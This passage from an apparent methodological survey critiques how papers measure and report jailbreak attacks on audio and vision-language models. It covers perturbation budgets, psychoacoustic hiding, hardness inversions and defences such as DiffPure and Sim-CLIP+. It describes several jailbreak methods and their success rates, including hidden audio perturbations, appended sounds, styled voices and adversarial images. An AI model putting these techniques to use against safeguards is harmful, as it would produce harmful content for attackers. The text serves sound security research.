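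The formula in *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2021), a later paper with the same main title, uses decibels in a third way, to compare the intensity of the whole attacked recording with that of the original. In the example above, this would give about +0.6 dB if the noise is unrelated to the speech. The same sound could therefore be correctly reported as −28 dB, 8 dB or 0.6 dB, depending on the definition used.

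SNR is an average over the whole recording, as PSNR is over an image. A perturbation that is hard to hear during a vowel may be obvious in the pause that follows, where no speech masks it. It helps to also calculate SNR in short windows and report the lowest value.

### Masking thresholds

A psychoacoustic model estimates what a listener can hear at each moment and frequency. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (Schönherr, Kohls et al., 2018) uses the model from MP3 compression, which discards parts of a recording that people are unlikely to miss to save space. People can't hear a sound below a certain level even in silence, and this threshold varies with frequency. A tone at 1,000 Hz raises the threshold for nearby frequencies, so a faint sound near 1,000 Hz becomes inaudible while an equally faint sound at a more distant frequency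 remains audible. Loud sounds also hide quieter ones shortly before and after them. The model combines these effects into a limit for every short window of time and band of frequencies.

Two perturbations with the same SNR can sound very different. One may be hidden by the strongest frequencies of the speech, while the other may stand out as a whistle in an otherwise quiet band. Schönherr and colleagues criticise Carlini and Wagner's limit for ignoring the sensitivities of human hearing.

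The effect may explain an oddity in *WaveGuard* (2021), a paper on defences. It calls an L-infinity limit of 500 steps on the 16-bit scale "fairly perceptible", but cites a limit of 400, less than 2 dB lower, for an attack by Qin and colleagues that was meant to be imperceptible. Both descriptions could be right if the perturbations are spread differently over time and frequency, but readers can't tell from the limits alone whether they are.

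A paper whose attack uses a psychoacoustic model should state by how many decibels the perturbation may exceed the hearing thresholds, and how much of the finished recording exceeds them. Schönherr and colleagues, for example, varied the permitted excess. The paper should also state the assumed playback level, because turning up the volume can make a sound audible that was below the threshold of hearing in silence. Schönherr and colleagues scale their calculation so that the strongest component is at 95 dB.

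They also ran two kinds of listening test. In the first, people wrote down what they heard. They understood the original speech as well as before, and nobody made out the hidden command. In the second, people rated the sound quality of different versions, and the psychoacoustic model improved the ratings considerably. The first test shows that the command was hidden, but only the second measures how the recording sounded, because listeners could miss the command and still hear plenty of noise.

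### WhisperInject and its listeners

*When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* (Dingeto, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes WhisperInject, a white-box jailbreak of models that accept speech. The usual carrier is a synthetic voice asking "How's the weather today?", and the perturbation makes the model answer with harmful text. The method has two stages, each with its own epsilon. The first stage perturbs a mel spectrogram solely to find a harmful reply for the second stage to target. The second stage perturbs the waveform that a listener would hear, and the results report its epsilon.

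This epsilon is an L-infinity limit on a scale from −1 to 1. The smallest value they tested, 0.2, is a fifth of the largest amplitude a file can hold and 13 times the limit that *WaveGuard* called fairly perceptible. These are the results for one model, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B:

| Epsilon | Steps on the 16-bit scale | Largest change measured | Success (StrongREJECT) | Success (LlamaGuard) | STOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
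| 0.2 | 6,554 | 0.21 | 87.0% | 91.3% | 0.696 |
| 0.3 | 9,830 | 0.31 | 65.2% | 82.6% | 0.648 |
| 0.5 | 16,384 | 0.51 | 82.6% | 91.3% | 0.591 |

StrongREJECT uses a language model to grade how specific and convincing a harmful reply is, and LlamaGuard classifies replies as safe or unsafe. The dip at 0.3 probably means little, because any perturbation allowed at 0.2 is also allowed at 0.3, and the percentages are consistent with a set of 23 requests, which would make the fall from 87.0% to 65.2% a difference of only five requests. Every measured change also exceeds its limit by 0.01, which is harder to explain. The formula for the perturbation keeps it strictly below epsilon, so a later step, perhaps saving the file, may have added the excess.

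A carrier on this scale can't peak above 1, so the perturbation's peak was at most about 14 dB below the carrier's at an epsilon of 0.2, and at most about 6 dB below it at 0.5. Even the 14 dB figure is just outside the loud end of Carlini and Wagner's interval. The perturbation's average level could be much lower than its peak, so an SNR would be useful here. With a carrier like the one in the worked example, a perturbation whose root-mean-square level was a quarter of the 0.2 limit would be as powerful as the speech.

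Dingeto and colleagues instead report short-time objective intelligibility (STOI), which estimates how understandable speech is by comparing the rise and fall of its loudness with that of the clean recording. Identical recordings score 1. STOI does not measure whether people notice noise. The scores stayed above 0.59, which Dingeto and colleagues take to mean that intelligibility was largely preserved. That may be so, but a score of 0.696 at the smallest budget also means that the perturbation changed the speech considerably.

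The listening test has the same limitation. Six people used headphones in a quiet place, heard each recording once, and answered whether it sounded like "How's the weather today?" They said yes every time. This is good evidence that people could still recognise the sentence despite the noise, though asking them to write down the words would have been a stricter test, because the question told them what the sentence was. The answers provide almost no evidence that the noise went unnoticed, since people can easily recognise a sentence over a crackling telephone line.

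The distinction matters because Dingeto and colleagues call the perturbations subtle and imagine a viral video that attacks the devices of people who play it. To show that the perturbations are subtle, they would need a blind test like the ones for images, in which people hear clean and attacked recordings and say whether anything sounds wrong.

### A sound after the user has spoken

Some attackers leave the user's speech alone and add a sound after it. *AUDIOJAILBREAK* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a strong adversary, who controls the whole spoken request, from a weak adversary, who can only play something after the user has finished speaking and doesn't know in advance what the user will say.

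Chen and colleagues' budgets show that an epsilon may have little to do with what listeners can hear. When the strong adversary attacks a single request, epsilon is 1, which barely limits the perturbation because a silent sample can move to any value the file can hold. For a perturbation that has to work with many requests, epsilon is 0.02. They chose this limit so that the model could still understand the spoken instruction. The weak adversary has no epsilon.

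An SNR that treats the added sound as a perturbation of the silence that would otherwise follow the user's speech would mostly reflect how long the sound lasts. The requests in Chen and colleagues' experiments average 6.7 seconds, so a sound as powerful as the speech would give an SNR of about 11 dB over the whole recording if it lasted half a second, and about 1 dB if it lasted five seconds. Measuring the added sound's distance from the attacker's original clip of music or birdsong wouldn't help either, since the victim never hears that clip without the perturbation.

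It is more useful to report how long the sound lasts, how loud it is compared with the user's voice, how soon it starts and what it sounds like. Chen and colleagues tested lengths of 0.5 and 5 seconds and delays of up to a tenth of a second. Most kinds of half-second sound worked every time, and sped-up speech worked more than 80% of the time. But an attack counted as successful if the model began its reply with a fixed, rude refusal. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this is probably easier than getting detailed harmful instructions, so any comparison with WhisperInject's rates should explain this difference.

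The paper also states that the attack is meant to hide the attacker's intent, not the sound itself. It does this by speeding up speech or by using harmless speech, sound effects or music as the carrier. In a listening test of the strong adversary's recordings, 30 people chose whether each clip contained a harmful instruction, a harmless one, an unclear one or none. They heard a harmful instruction in 83% of the undisguised attack clips, no instruction in 90% of the clips with sound effects or music, and an unclear instruction in 65% of the sped-up clips.

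These differences are large, but the test used only three clips for each kind of attack. It supports the claim that people don't recognise a harmful instruction. Somebody who hears half a second of music straight after asking a question may still wonder where it came from, and testing for that is more relevant to the weak adversary.

### Edits to timing, pitch and volume

Song and colleagues start from AJailBench, their benchmark of 1,495 spoken jailbreak requests, and edit the recordings in seven ways, including changes of volume, pitch and speed, short cuts, fades, and added noises such as rain. A norm would exaggerate how much several of these edits change what a listener hears. Doubling the amplitude adds a perturbation equal to the original recording, which gives an SNR of 0 dB although every word is still there. Delaying a steady 200 Hz tone by 2.5 milliseconds turns its peaks into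 troughs. The difference is twice as large as the tone and the SNR is −6 dB, but a listener hears the same tone. If the speed changes, the two recordings differ in length, and subtracting them sample by sample makes no sense.

Song and colleagues limit the loss of meaning instead. They run each edited recording through speech recognition and compare the transcript with the original. To choose a threshold, they had three students rate the intelligibility of 150 recordings from 0 to 10. After 13 rounds of added edits, most recordings scored below 4, which on their scale means most of the speech is distorted. They set the threshold at 0.638, the average similarity of the transcripts at that point.

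That limit is lenient, since most recordings were already hard to understand by that point. Song and colleagues stopped at ten rounds in the attack itself and checked the recordings by hand. Even so, some of the reported gain may come from models that couldn't make out the request and gave a harmless answer without refusing. The share of replies without a refusal phrase, which the paper counts as the success rate, rose for all five models tested, from 23.5% to 31.4% for GPT-4o. But the share of replies that broke the usage policy fell for all five, from 35.0% to 24.9% for GPT-4o, and the replies became less relevant to the request. The comparison isn't exact, because the policy figures for unedited speech seem to come from the full benchmark and the success rates from a smaller set.

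A report on such edits should therefore give the settings that a listener would notice, such as the change in speed, the shift in pitch, the length of each cut and the level of any added noise. It should also give the share of words that people still transcribe correctly, next to the same figure for the unedited recording. (If the attacker tries random edits until one works, the number of tries matters too.)

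### A change in the tone of voice

With a newly synthesised voice there may be no reference recording at all. Yu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Now You Hear Me*, wrap harmful requests in a story, then have a speech program read the text in one of five styles, for example with authority or with warmth. No perturbation exists to measure, and any listener can hear the request. The natural comparison is between the same words as text, in a neutral voice and in the chosen style. Yu and colleagues give these success rates on AdvBench, a list of 520 harmful requests:

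| Form of the request | GPT-4o Realtime | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qwen2.5-Omni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 44.4% | 86.1% | 98.8% |
| Neutral voice | 48.6% | 88.0% | 80.3% |
| Styled voice | 57.9% | 88.7% | 84.6% |

Yu and colleagues conclude that the improvement over text comes from delivery. But for Gemini the styled voice adds less than one percentage point to the neutral one, and for Qwen2.5-Omni both voices do worse than text. Yu and colleagues also label the styled voice as authoritative, but its figures match the best of the five styles in a more detailed table, where the authoritative voice reaches 53.65% on GPT-4o Realtime. The neutral voice scores 56.15% on Qwen2.5-Omni in the detailed table but 80.3% in the table above. This 24-point gap between two versions of the baseline is larger than any effect of style in the table above.

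The story seems to matter much more than the voice. When Yu and colleagues used harmful requests without the story, an urgent voice raised success from 1.0% to 1.6% on GPT-4o Realtime and from 4.3% to 5.6% on Gemini. In recordings of human speakers, an authoritative delivery beat a plain one by ten percentage points on both models they tested, a difference of two requests out of 20.

To isolate the effect of delivery, a paper would have to keep the words, voice and loudness the same and report the duration, speaking rate and pitch of each version. It should name the speech program and the instructions that set the style. Listeners could then confirm that the versions contain the same words and differ in tone as intended.

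### Files and loudspeakers

Carlini and Wagner, Schönherr and colleagues, and Dingeto and colleagues all gave their recordings to the model as files. A loudspeaker, a room and a microphone each change the sound, so a success rate for files may not hold for playback through the air. Dingeto and colleagues acknowledge this, though in their viral video example the sound would have to travel through a room to reach somebody else's device.

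Chen and colleagues tested playback in a room of 10 × 4 × 3.5 metres, with noise from an air conditioner, a clock, traffic and people talking outside. They name the loudspeakers and the phone that served as the microphone. For the weak adversary, one loudspeaker played the user's request and another played the added sound. On average across eight models, 78% of individual trials worked with the loudspeakers 1 metre from the microphone, 60% at 2 metres and 37% at 3 metres.

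The placement of the loudspeakers also matters. On one model, Qwen-Audio, the attack worked at least once in ten trials for every request when the loudspeakers were 1 metre away on opposite sides of the microphone, but for only 70% of requests when both were on the same side at the same distance. A version of the attack that didn't account for echoes never worked through the air, even with no limit on the perturbation.

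A report on playback should include a sketch of the room with the positions of the loudspeakers, the microphone and any listeners. It should give the sound level at the microphone and at the listeners' seats, as well as the background noise level. The listening test should take place in the same room, because traffic outside may cover noise that is obvious through headphones, and a small loudspeaker may add a buzz to a perturbation that was inaudible in the file.

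## Why are unconstrained attacks hard to compare with norm-bounded ones?

A success rate at a limit of 16/255 covers only pictures close to a reference input, while a success rate with no limit may include pictures that resemble nothing in particular. Which rate matters depends on whether the attacker has to hide the picture. Users who attack their own assistant have no need to hide it and could upload plain static, but an outsider who plants a picture for somebody else might need to. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* makes the same distinction, but only suggests that the outsider might face stricter constraints.

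### Which attackers need a limit?

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* sorts attackers by what they may submit:

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| An input the attacker didn't choose, with changes nobody can detect | No convincing example found |
| An input the attacker didn't choose, with any change that preserves its content | A pirated boxing match, cropped or re-filmed to get past copyright software |
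| Anything that a person would take for a real input | A television advert that also gives a voice assistant a command |
| Anything that carries certain content | Image spam that still has to show its advert |
| Anything at all | An object that gets a stolen phone's face recognition to unlock it |

A small norm limit best fits the first row, which has no convincing example. Attackers often benefit from subtlety, for instance because the attack takes longer to discover, but if a subtle change doesn't work, they can usually make a more obvious one or start from a different picture. An attacker who plants a picture belongs in the third row. For that attacker, a limit of 64/255 around one fixed photograph is too strict in that they could have chosen another photograph, and probably too loose in that noise of that size is easy to see.

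Carlini and colleagues defend norm limits by arguing that a model that fails under one will almost certainly fail under realistic conditions. This holds if the realistic attacker could submit every picture that the norm-bounded attacker could. The argument therefore applies to users who attack their own assistant, provided they have the same access to the model as the norm-bounded attacker. It applies to someone who plants a picture only if the perturbed picture still looks ordinary. In either case, a model that withstood every attack within 16/255 of some photographs may still be vulnerable to an unconstrained attacker.

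### One attack with three limits and with none

In *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023) ran the same attack under three L-infinity limits and with no limit. Their models are now old, but few comparisons show the effect of the budget so directly. They had white-box access to a 13-billion-parameter version of MiniGPT-4 and collected 66 insulting sentences about a gender, a race and humanity in general. They then adjusted a picture over 5,000 steps of projected gradient descent to make the model more likely to write those sentences.

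To test the pictures, they paired each one with 40 harmful instructions that had not been used to make it. They sampled ten replies to each instruction and judged each reply by hand. The success rates below are percentages of replies, and the percentage of instructions that worked at least once would be higher.

| Picture | Identity attacks | Disinformation | Violence and crime | Malice towards humanity | All replies |
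|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary panda | 26.2% | 48.9% | 50.1% | 20.0% | 40% |
| 16/255 | 61.5% | 58.9% | 80.0% | 50.0% | 67% |
| 32/255 | 70.0% | 74.4% | 87.3% | 73.3% | 78% |
| 64/255 | 77.7% | 84.4% | 81.3% | 53.3% | 79% |
| No limit | 78.5% | 91.1% | 84.0% | 63.3% | 82% |

The percentages fit 13, 9, 15 and 3 instructions in the four categories, which add up to the stated 40. The last column is calculated using these counts as weights.

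Success on identity attacks and disinformation rises with every increase in the budget. Success on violence and on malice towards humanity (which Qi and colleagues call "X-risk") peaks at 32/255, falls at 64/255 and partly recovers with no limit. Over all 400 replies, success rises at every step, but a plain average of the four categories falls from 76% at 32/255 to 74% at 64/255, because it gives the three X-risk instructions as much weight as the fifteen on violence. Whether raising the budget from 32/255 to 64/255 appears to help therefore depends on how the results are averaged.

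MiniGPT-4 complied with half of the violent requests when shown the unmodified panda picture, so its 80% compliance at 16/255 is a gain of 30 percentage points. Across all replies, the attack gained 27 points at the smallest budget and 42 with no limit.

### How a larger budget can lower success

Write *B* with a subscript for the set of pictures that a budget allows. Every picture within 16/255 of the panda is also within 32/255 of it, and so on, which makes the sets nested:

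$$B_{16} \subset B_{32} \subset B_{64} \subset B_{\text{all}}$$

The attack tries to minimise a loss, which is low when the model is likely to write the insulting sentences *y*₁ to *y*₆₆ after seeing the picture *x′*:

$$L(x') = -\sum_{i=1}^{66} \log p(y_i \mid x')$$

Because the sets are nested, the lowest achievable loss cannot get worse as the budget grows:

$$\min_{x' \in B_{16}} L(x') \;\ge\; \min_{x' \in B_{32}} L(x') \;\ge\; \min_{x' \in B_{64}} L(x') \;\ge\; \min_{x' \in B_{\text{all}}} L(x')$$

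The same is true of the highest achievable success rate. But the attack searches for the picture with the lowest loss, not the highest success rate, and Qi and colleagues then measure that picture's success on different text. Suppose the lowest-loss picture within 32/255 has a loss of 100 and succeeds 80% of the time, and a picture that only the 64/255 limit allows has a loss of 90 and succeeds 70% of the time. When the limit rises, a perfect search would switch from the first picture to the second, and the measured success rate would fall by ten percentage points.

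The training sentences are insults, while many of the test instructions ask for something else, such as false medical claims or help with a crime. One set of results suggests this mismatch matters. Qi and colleagues also tested the pictures on 1,225 text openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a benchmark meant to provoke toxic continuations, and used an automatic classifier to flag the replies. On MiniGPT-4, the share flagged as identity attacks, the category closest to the training sentences, rose with the budget from 8.4% to 14.6%, 15.9% and 17.4%. The share flagged as profanity rose to 49.6% at 64/255, then fell to 43.3% with no limit. But on the other two models, identity attacks peaked at 32/255, so the mismatch can't be the whole explanation.

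The search itself is also imperfect. Each step could change a pixel value by 1/255, so 5,000 steps were more than enough to reach the edge of any budget, but nothing guarantees that they led to the best picture there. These are the shares of replies to the same benchmark that the classifier flagged for at least one of six kinds of toxicity:

| Model | Ordinary picture | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 | No limit |
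|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 34.8% | 53.6% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 66.0% |
| InstructBLIP | 34.2% | 61.3% | 60.2% | 59.9% | 55.7% |
| LLaVA | 9.2% | 30.3% | 52.3% | 51.5% | 50.6% |

On InstructBLIP, the smallest budget gave the highest score, and every increase lowered it slightly. The final losses would help explain why. If the loss was lower at 64/255 than at 16/255, the search worked but loss on the training text was a poor predictor of the test score, whereas a higher loss would mean the search failed.

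Some of these differences may be due to chance. For the three instructions on malice towards humanity, the success rate fell from 73.3% to 53.3%, or from 22 successful replies out of 30 to 16. If the replies are independent, the 95% margin of error on that difference is about 24 percentage points, so the fall could easily be noise. The 6-point fall on violence has a margin of about 8, so it could also be noise. The 17-point rise in identity attacks from the smallest budget to no limit has a margin of 11, so it is probably real for these instructions and pictures. Other instructions, or a second run of the attack, could produce a different pattern.

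But noise from a small test can't explain every drop. Qi and colleagues also gave MiniGPT-4 1,000 harmful prompts from another collection and scored the replies with three automatic graders. By all three measures, more replies were harmful at a budget of 32/255 than at 64/255. The largest gap was in the share of replies that a model of human preferences rated as very poor. It fell from 56.5% at 32/255 to 43.7% at 64/255, far more than the margin of error of about 4 points.

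*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* calls this a hardness inversion, in which a model appears more robust against a strictly more powerful attacker. Carlini and colleagues advise researchers to check for it, since an attack whose success ever falls as the budget grows is probably flawed. The score at the larger budget then underestimates what an attacker could do with that budget. This is true even when the attack did minimise its loss and the only problem was the training text, though "flawed" seems a little harsh in that case.

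An attacker who may change the panda by up to 64/255 could submit the picture made under 32/255, so the success rate at each budget should be at least the best rate at any smaller budget around the same reference input. For violence, this correction gives 80.0%, 87.3%, 87.3% and 87.3%. Taking the best of several noisy scores exaggerates success somewhat, so it is better to choose the picture using one set of requests and report its success rate on another.

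### The panda and the noise

In Qi and colleagues' experiments, the three norm-bounded attacks started from a photograph of a panda, while the unconstrained attack started from random noise. The success rate on disinformation rose from 84.4% with a norm-bounded attack to 91.1% with the unconstrained one, but this could be because the attack had no limit, because noise is a better starting point, or both.

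A search of 5,000 steps covers very little of the set of all pictures, so where it begins can affect where it ends up. This problem remains even though the set includes every picture near the panda, so its best picture is at least as good as the best bounded one.

To separate the two effects, researchers could also run the unconstrained attack starting from the panda, and run bounded attacks around a picture of noise. The ordinary panda provides a baseline for how often MiniGPT-4 complies when given a normal photograph, but they would also need a baseline for the unconstrained picture, using random noise that no attack has adjusted. If the unadjusted noise alone made the model comply more often, it would account for some of the attack's apparent effect.

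Repeating the bounded attacks from several photographs would also help. Pixel values can't go below 0 or above 255, so dark and bright photographs allow different changes, and we can't tell from a single panda photograph how much this affects the results.

### Reporting distortion instead

An unconstrained attack on a classifier should always succeed, so its success rate is uninformative. Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the mean or median distance between the successful images and the originals instead. Alternatively, researchers can choose a maximum distance, state it, and count every image beyond it as a failure.

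*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* shows how useful this can be. It describes an attack that adjusted a picture until the model wrote a chosen toxic phrase. The attack had an "arbitrarily large" epsilon and succeeded every time on all four models, so the success rates don't distinguish them. The distances do:

| Model | Success | Mean L2 distortion |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Adapter | 100% | 3.91 |
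| MiniGPT-4 (instruction-tuned) | 100% | 2.51 |
| MiniGPT-4 (trained on human feedback) | 100% | 2.71 |
| LLaVA | 100% | 0.86 |

The attack needed smaller changes for LLaVA than for the other models. The paper describes LLaVA as ten times more vulnerable, but the mean distances differ only by a factor of about 3 to 4.5.

The paper gives no pixel scale with these distances, so it is hard to tell how small the changes were. For a 224 × 224 image with values from 0 to 1, a distance of 0.86 means a root-mean-square change of about 0.6 levels on the 0–255 scale, and 3.91 means about 2.6 levels. If the attack worked on normalised values, the changes were perhaps a quarter of that size, and rounding to whole levels might erase many of them. The attack also stopped as soon as it succeeded, so a longer search might find smaller changes. For the version of MiniGPT-4 trained on human feedback, the distance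 is 2.71 ± 2.12. That spread is wide for a quantity that can't be negative, so it would be useful to report the median as well.

Each attack started from a random image, so the result was static that differed slightly from other static. A short distance therefore doesn't mean that the image would have looked harmless. It shows that a successful attack image lies close to almost any random starting point. The paper reports the distances to show how easy the attack is. It also states that an attacker has no inherent reason to keep the distortion small.

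For jailbreaks more generally, the argument for leaving out the success rate is weaker than for classifiers. A well-trained model could refuse a harmful request whatever image it was given, so if an unconstrained attack succeeds less than 100% of the time, that may reflect the model as well as the attack. Qi and colleagues' 82% is informative for this reason, though we can't tell from it how many failures a better search would have turned into successes. If there is a reference input, it makes sense to report both the success rate and the distance.

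The rule also assumes that each altered picture either works or doesn't. That was true of the toxic phrases, since the attack made a separate picture for each phrase. Qi and colleagues' pictures are universal, and each works with only some requests, so there is no single distance at which one of them starts to work. One can instead choose a success rate and report the smallest tested budget that reaches it. For a target of 75% over all replies, that budget would be 32/255.

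### Pictures with no reference input

Some attacks make a new picture instead of altering an existing one, so there is no original from which to measure a distance. Researchers often call these pictures unrestricted adversarial examples if people can still tell what they show but the classifier gets them wrong. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* gives an older example, image spam, in which the sender composes an advert from scratch to get past a filter.

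Jailbreaks that use text or generated images have the same problem. *Securing Vision-Language Models with a Robust Encoder Against Jailbreak and Adversarial Attacks* (Hossain and Imteaj, 2024) tests its defence against HADES, which puts the harmful instruction into the picture as text, combines this with an image from an image generator, and adds a perturbation.

A blank white page is a poor reference for an image of text, because the distance from it doesn't depend on what the text says. If black letters cover a tenth of a page of 224 × 224 pixels, the L-infinity distance is 255/255. The L2 distance is about 123 with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, five times the largest possible under an L-infinity limit of 16/255. A bread recipe whose letters cover the same area would be just as far from the blank page. Making the letters larger increases the L2 distance without changing the request,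 and even a single black dot has an L-infinity distance of 255/255. The random noise from which an image generator starts is also a poor reference, because almost none of it remains in the finished image.

For these pictures, a paper should instead describe what they contain and how the researchers made them, including the wording and size of the text, the name of the generator and the number of images discarded. The most useful comparisons are with the same request as ordinary text, both alone and next to a blank picture, because they show how much the picture adds. HADES combines unconstrained and norm-bounded attacks. Its last stage has a reference input, the picture before the perturbation, so researchers can state an epsilon for it and give the success rate with and without that stage.

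"Unconstrained" can also mean very different things for different kinds of input. Qi and colleagues compared their pictures with an unconstrained text attack that could choose any 32 tokens, as many as MiniGPT-4 uses for a picture. They estimate that this allows at most 10¹²⁸ texts, while there are about 10³⁶²⁵⁰⁷ pictures of 224 × 224 pixels. Even a limit of 16/255 allows up to about 10²²⁸⁶⁰⁰ pictures around a single photograph, so the bounded picture attack had far more possible inputs to choose from than the unconstrained text attack. The text attack also took about 12 times as much computation and, on violence, lowered the success rate from 50.1% to 24.0%. Qi and colleagues caution that better search methods for text could narrow the gap.

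### Defences tested at one budget

A defence can look strong or weak depending on the budget of the attack that researchers use to test it. Qi and colleagues tested DiffPure, which adds noise to the incoming picture and then uses an image generator to clean it up. These are the shares of MiniGPT-4's replies to RealToxicityPrompts that the classifier flagged, with three levels of added noise:

| Attack | No defence | Noise 0.25 | Noise 0.5 | Noise 0.75 |
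|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 53.6% | 49.8% | 37.5% | 48.1% |
| 32/255 | 59.4% | 48.8% | 32.7% | 36.1% |
| 64/255 | 67.2% | 29.9% | 37.1% | 39.3% |
| No limit | 66.0% | 33.8% | 32.8% | 31.0% |

The share for an ordinary picture was 34.8%. A team that tested only the unconstrained attack would conclude that DiffPure works completely at every noise level, while one that tested only the 16/255 attack would find that the lowest level hardly helps. Qi and colleagues conclude that all three levels are effective, which is hard to reconcile with the first row.

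The results also don't show what an attacker with a larger budget could do. At the lowest noise level, DiffPure lets through 49.8% at 16/255 but 29.9% at 64/255. An attacker with a budget of 64/255 could submit the 16/255 picture and get the higher figure. It isn't clear why the less altered picture survived the cleaning better, and it may be a quirk of these pictures. None of them were designed to get past DiffPure, and Qi and colleagues acknowledge that an attack adapted to the defence might do better.

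Hossain and Imteaj defend the vision encoder itself. Their method, Sim-CLIP+, trains it on pairs of clean and perturbed photographs so that it produces similar features for both. The perturbations in training had an L-infinity limit of 4/255. For the test, they used Qi and colleagues' attack at 16/255 and 128/255, which are 4 and 32 times the training limit. They gave each model 100 prompts and averaged the toxicity scores across several categories. For a LLaVA model with 13 billion parameters, the averages were:

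| Defence | 16/255 | 128/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.8% | 30.4% |
| JailGuard | 15.0% | 16.4% |
| DiffPure, noise 0.25 | 18.8% | 15.5% |
| DiffPure, noise 0.75 | 17.4% | 15.2% |
| FARE | 21.0% | 15.2% |
| Sim-CLIP+ | 14.1% | 14.2% |

JailGuard alters the input in several ways and compares the replies. FARE is another encoder trained with a limit of 4/255. Sim-CLIP+ has the lowest score at both budgets, but the order of the others changes, which testing at only one budget would have missed. JailGuard drops from second at 16/255 to last at 128/255, while FARE rises from last to a tie for second.

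FARE and both versions of DiffPure also score better against the larger budget, another hardness inversion. If both attacks started from the same photograph, an attacker with a budget of 128/255 could use the 16/255 picture against FARE and get 21.0%, not 15.2%. Hossain and Imteaj made the attack pictures with a LLaVA model but don't state whether it contained the defended encoder. If it contained the original encoder, the test measures how well pictures made for one encoder work on another, and is much weaker evidence about an attacker who has the defended model's weights.

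Some of the scores need checking. Hossain and Imteaj say that FARE at 16/255 is worse than no defence, but the seven undefended scores average 21.4%, not 20.8%, which would make FARE slightly better than no defence. One of the seven, the share of replies with at least one kind of toxicity, is 43%. If the definitions are right, this is impossible, because the share for general toxicity alone is 48%.

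The scores for Sim-CLIP+ hardly change between the two budgets. Either the defence is very strong or these pictures have no effect on the defended model, in which case the remaining 14% comes from the prompts. The results don't include a test with an unmodified picture, which would have shown which explanation is right. With only 100 prompts, small differences between defences could also be due to chance. At 16/255, 34% of replies contain some toxicity with Sim-CLIP+ and 38% with JailGuard, but the 95% margin of error on that difference is about 13 points.

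There is a further reason to doubt that Sim-CLIP+ is robust at 128/255. That budget is large enough to turn any photograph into a plain grey rectangle. It also allows an even blend of the photograph with any other picture. If a pixel value is *r* in the photograph and *t* in the other picture, the blend changes it by

$$\left|\frac{r+t}{2}-r\right| = \frac{|t-r|}{2} \le 127.5$$

The other picture could be a page of large, readable text. A claim of robustness at 128/255 would therefore have to cover written instructions that show through a photograph. The tests with HADES suggest that this would be difficult, since it still succeeded against Sim-CLIP+ 64% to 74% of the time, depending on the model and the kind of request. This isn't proof, because the judge and the prompts were different and HADES uses more than text, but it is a good reason to describe the result as robustness to one kind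 of picture at 128/255 rather than to everything the limit allows.

Training against small perturbations can still be worthwhile if an attacker plants a picture that has to look ordinary. But Qi and colleagues point out that a user attacking their own assistant doesn't need the perturbation to be imperceptible, so the small bounds that such defences assume no longer apply.

### Comparisons that work

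The best way to compare them is to plot attack success against perturbation budget. Carlini and colleagues recommend such curves for classifiers, and the curves also work for any jailbreak that starts from a reference input. A budget of 0 gives the success rate of the unmodified picture, and under L-infinity a budget of 255/255 imposes no limit. An unconstrained attack can appear at the right-hand end of the curve, provided it starts from the same picture and gets the same number of steps.

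The computation needed to measure success rates across budgets depends on the attack. If an attack looks for the smallest change that works, researchers can run it once per picture, sort the distances and read off the success rate at every budget. An attack like Qi and colleagues' needs a separate run for each budget, and ideally several runs from several photographs. If two attacks' curves of success rate against budget cross, one attack is stronger at small budgets and the other at large ones, so calling either stronger without naming a budget would be misleading.

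Without a reference input, researchers can still rank attacks that follow the same rules. For example, two ways of putting text into a picture are comparable if they use the same requests, models, judge and number of attempts. Ranking them by norm against a faint perturbation makes less sense. Carlini and colleagues similarly consider it meaningless to compare a defence that withstands L-infinity perturbations with one that withstands changes to a limited number of pixels.

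A reader can compare different kinds of attack by their success rates if the attacker could use any of them. Suppose an unconstrained attack succeeds 90% of the time and a norm-bounded attack succeeds 60% of the time, under otherwise identical conditions. The unconstrained attack is better for a user who attacks their own assistant. If the attacker has to get the picture past another person, it makes more sense to use a version of Carlini and colleagues' threshold and count every picture that viewers reject as suspicious as a failure. If viewers reject 70% of the unconstrained pictures and 10% of the bounded ones, whether or not the pictures work, the success rates become 27% and 54%, and the bounded attack is twice as effective.

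## What should a paper say about the attacker's access to the model?

Most papers describe the attacker's access with a single label. "White-box" usually means that the attacker has the model's weights, "black-box" that they don't, and "grey-box" something in between. Athalye and colleagues complained in 2018 that researchers used these words, along with "no-box", for several slightly different threat models and often gave the same word more than one meaning. Their own "white-box" attacker knows the classifier and the defence in full, except that if the defence is randomised, the attacker knows only the distribution of the random values, not the values the defence will draw.

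Official terminology still uses the labels white-box, grey-box and black-box. The taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge, among other things. In slides on the subject, co-author Vassilev divides knowledge into these three categories. They are fine for organising a literature, but success rates can vary enormously within a single category.

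### Facts to state instead of a label

Athalye and colleagues decline to redefine the words and list what a defender might reveal or keep secret. Their list covers the model's architecture and weights, the training algorithm and data, any randomness when the model runs, and whether the attacker can send queries and what comes back. They had classifiers in mind. Chat models need a few additions, because they also take text and usually have a system prompt, the operator's standing instructions:

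| Fact | What to state |
|---|---|
| Weights and gradients | Does the attacker have the whole target model, a part of it (such as a public vision encoder), or neither? |
| Output | Does the attacker see probabilities, the text of the reply, or only whether the model refused? |
| Preprocessing | Does the attacker know how the software resizes, compresses or resamples the input? |
| System prompt and chat format | Does the attacker know the exact text, and did they use it when computing the attack? |
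| Control of the input | Does the attacker control the image or audio alone, or also the user's text? |
| Randomness | At what temperature does the model sample its replies, and can the attacker ask for another? |
| Filters | Does the attacker know which defences stand before or after the model? |
| Surrogates | Which models, in which versions, did the attacker use, and what do they share with the target? |
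| Earlier contact | Did the attacker send anything to the target before the final attempt, and how did they use the replies? |

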